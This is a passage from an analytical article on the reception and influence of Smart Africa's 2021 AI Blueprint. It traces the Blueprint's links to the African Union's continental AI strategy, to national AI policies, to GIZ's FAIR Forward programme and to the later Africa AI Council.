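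### Launch and follow-up

No known press release, news report or event programme, in English or French, documents a launch event or an endorsement by Smart Africa's board of heads of state.

The board has handled other blueprints more publicly. It expected to launch several at its ninth meeting, and in November 2025 it formally validated one on digital health on the sidelines of that year's Transform Africa Summit, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Board Approves the Digital Health Blueprint* (2025). The board may never have voted on the AI Blueprint, or may have approved it without publicity. The digital health announcement was paid content from a communications agency in Paris, and the alliance may have spent less on publicity in 2021.

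The Blueprint is best read as advice from the secretariat and its partners, with a foreword by one president. It did not have board approval, which would have shown that the heads of state at least accepted the recommendations.

Smart Africa planned practical work based on the Blueprint. The undated notice for the Transform Africa Summit session on AI and climate change describes a "pilot level" phase, in which the secretariat was helping member states write national AI strategies, developing pilot projects and organising workshops based on the Blueprint. The notice doesn't name the states or report any results. It was partly a pitch, since one aim of the session was to find private sponsors for the Innovate Africa Challenge, a start-up competition.

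This sequence was normal for Smart Africa. GIZ (2025) describes blueprints and pilot projects as ways to test the market, after which the alliance can extend the feasible projects to several countries.

The Innovate Africa Challenge is the only one of these activities with a documented outcome. Smart Africa ran the first edition, on AI for climate action, with FAIR Forward. GIZ's *Replication part (5)* (2026) lists a weather information dataset from the winning team, Imarika. Climate was one of FAIR Forward's main themes, but it was not among the five sectors the Blueprint's working group had chosen. This pilot followed the German programme's priorities at least as closely as the working group's.

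### The African Union's strategy

There is no evidence that anyone tabled the Blueprint at the African Union (AU). The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) doesn't mention it when describing the strategy's origins. That account goes straight from the communications ministers' 2019 request for a working group to November 2023, when the ministers approved a "conceptual framework" on AI. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the framework and instructed the AU Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. In April 2024 the commission held online consultations on AI's benefits and risks, the capabilities Africa needed, and international cooperation.

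African ministers endorsed the continental artificial intelligence strategy at a virtual meeting in June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra the following month.

The Blueprint could have been tabled at the fourth ordinary session of the ministers' committee, which must have fallen between the third in 2019 and the fifth in 2023. The minutes of the fourth session would be the first place to look.

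The AU knew about the Blueprint. In a sentence in its survey of earlier regional initiatives, it says that Smart Africa and several partners had developed the Blueprint, then lists the five pillars and cites Smart Africa's website in a footnote. It doesn't praise or criticise the Blueprint there, or mention South Africa. The AU also describes FAIR Forward in the survey, but in a separate entry that doesn't connect the programme to the Blueprint.

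The next entry in the survey is a 2021 report, also called "AI for Africa", by the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and an AU panel on emerging technologies. According to the AU's summary, it emphasised skills, infrastructure, research and innovation, regulation and partnerships, which are nearly the same as the Blueprint's five pillars. NEPAD was among the Blueprint's credited contributors, so ideas could have passed in either direction. But borrowing is hard to prove, because anyone listing what African countries needed for AI in 2021 would probably have produced something similar.

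The same problem applies to the AU's 2024 strategy. Like the Blueprint, it puts agriculture, health and education first, asks countries to pool data and computing power, and proposes an independent body on AI ethics. To justify its choice of sectors, the AU cites Africa's agrarian economy, the Sustainable Development Goals and Agenda 2063, but not the Blueprint.

The Blueprint treats new rules as a last resort, while the AU wants states to enforce and amend their existing laws first, then look for gaps in areas such as protection for platform workers and the approval of AI as a medical device. The AU also recommends independent institutions that can enforce standards and offer redress to people harmed by AI. The difference partly reflects the time between the two documents. ChatGPT came out about a year after the Blueprint, and the AU's list of risks includes disinformation and other harms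 from generative AI.

The continuity is clearer in the people involved. Besides Gakwaya, the AU acknowledges Rachel Adams, whose presentation is the source of the Blueprint's "Country X" footnote. The contributors to AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* include Babu Sena Paul of the University of Johannesburg, apparently the Babu Paul who edited the Blueprint. All three may have drawn on the Blueprint's ideas, although each had also done other work on AI.

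After July 2024, the Blueprint had an official competitor in the African Union's AI strategy, which calls for helping member states develop national strategies in line with it. Smart Africa had intended the Blueprint for much the same purpose.

### Use in national strategies

BMZ has presented the Blueprint as a model that countries can use. The timing would allow for this. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) has a table of national strategies as of April 2026, in which 15 African countries adopted one in 2022 or later. (One of them, Lesotho, also appears among the countries still preparing a strategy.)

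Governments had many other models, however. By the AU's count, 67 countries worldwide developed AI strategies between 2017 and 2023. UNESCO's member states adopted a global recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, the year of the Blueprint, so Smart Africa's guide had competition from a UN agency almost from the start. UNESCO followed the recommendation with a method for assessing a country's readiness, and later gave the AU technical support for the continental strategy.

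Rwanda is the country most likely to have used the Blueprint. It hosts Smart Africa's secretariat, contributed to the Blueprint and adopted an AI policy soon afterwards, in 2022 according to the OECD or 2023 according to the AU. The AU's summary of that policy includes building skills and creating an open, secure data ecosystem, which are also aims of the Blueprint. Ghana is less likely to have used it, since it was not credited as a contributor. It is also unclear when Ghana adopted an AI policy. The OECD gives 2023, but in 2024 the AU listed Ghana only among countries that had taken "significant steps" towards one.

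Any resemblance to the Blueprint in either country could also have come from FAIR Forward, which says it helped to develop AI strategies and frameworks in countries including Rwanda, Ghana and South Africa. Its advisers could have given a government the same advice directly rather than through the Blueprint.

A citation in a national strategy would be better evidence of the Blueprint's influence, but none has been found for South Africa, Rwanda or Ghana. Neither the AU's summaries of national strategies nor the OECD's table credits the Blueprint with influencing any of them. This doesn't rule out influence, because officials often use guidance without citing it. A line-by-line comparison with the national texts might reveal borrowed passages, and records of Smart Africa's workshops would show which governments attended.

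South Africa fits least well with the claim that the Blueprint served as a model. It championed the Blueprint, a guide to writing AI strategies, but was still developing its own strategy in April 2026, more than four years after the Blueprint was published. The OECD's table lists a South African policy framework dated 2024. In their International Science Council case study, *South Africa*, Chiwewe and Marivate (2025) list the Blueprint first among the "regional frameworks" by which the country has embraced AI. The same list of key points ends with the need for a comprehensive national AI strategy, and they later call the lack of one an "overriding challenge".

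South Africa's presidential commission on the fourth industrial revolution studied the strategies of 13 countries, including India, China, Kenya and Tunisia. Chiwewe and Marivate report that the commission's findings informed the science department's ten-year plan. They do not name the Blueprint as an influence on that plan or on the recommendations for a national strategy that the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research was preparing.

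### Reviews and passing mentions

No review assessing the Blueprint's recommendations has been found. The published comments are short descriptions, mostly in documents about other subjects.

Chiwewe and Marivate come closest to praise, but it is directed at South Africa rather than the Blueprint. They describe the Blueprint's purpose but do not assess whether it achieved that purpose. The AU's sentence on the Blueprint is neutral.

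The most favorable description is the abstract on uKESA, which credits the Blueprint with "concrete policy recommendations" and with laying the foundation for coordinated strategies across Africa. The abstract is based on the Blueprint itself, so it isn't an independent opinion.

The Blueprint has no academic reviews. As a guide for civil servants, it can be useful without them, but their absence means that nobody has publicly examined its less obvious proposals, such as the "certificates of good character" for companies that share data, or asked who would pay for a pan-African cloud. Nobody has published a critique of how the Blueprint was produced, either.

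### FAIR Forward's closing reports

FAIR Forward ended in 2026 and published an impact report with a five-part "replication kit", a collection of its methods and products for others to reuse. The Blueprint has a small place in it. The list of handbooks includes reading for nine questions a policymaker might ask, and the Blueprint is listed for the last, on key recommendations for African policymakers. For officials who want to learn from other countries, the list includes GIZ's *AI Playbook* (2025), which has chapters on Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia.

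*Replication part (5)* does not list the Blueprint among its global policy actions, although it includes the start-up challenge with Smart Africa. GIZ may have regarded the Blueprint as Smart Africa's achievement, or as too old to feature. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim about Smart Africa's 34 countries on the programme's web page.

That page has figures for other results, including 91 open datasets and training for more than 256,400 professionals, but none for the number of governments that used the Blueprint.

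### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa's main AI project since 2025 has been a council rather than a new edition of the Blueprint. In February 2025, the alliance announced that it would launch the Africa AI Council that April, around a summit in Kigali (Kassouwi, 2025, *Smart Africa to Launch African AI Council Next April*). Its steering committee endorsed the plan, and the board formally established the council in November, according to allAfrica. As a standing body, the council is closer to the AI forum that Ramaphosa suggested in 2020 than the Blueprint was.

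CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* lists five areas for the council to coordinate. Most have a counterpart in the Blueprint and in the AUDA-NEPAD report from the same year.

| Blueprint, 2021 | AUDA-NEPAD report, 2021 | Africa AI Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Skills | Skills |
| From lab to market | Research and innovation | Market use cases |
| Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Computing infrastructure; data infrastructure |
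| Regulation | Regulation | Governance policies |
| Networking | Partnerships | No separate area |

It is unclear whether the council's agenda came from the Blueprint. Smart Africa produced both, and the Blueprint's roadmap had already proposed shared data and computing. But the agenda matches AUDA-NEPAD's report about as well, and no public statement has surfaced in which Smart Africa presents the council as a continuation of the Blueprint.

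The council also has different backers and advisers. Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the council's strategic plan, according to ITWeb's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. Qhala was also working on an index of AI talent, a framework for a pan-African research centre and a toolkit on AI governance. The toolkit could replace much of the Blueprint's advice on regulation and ethics if Smart Africa gives it to governments.
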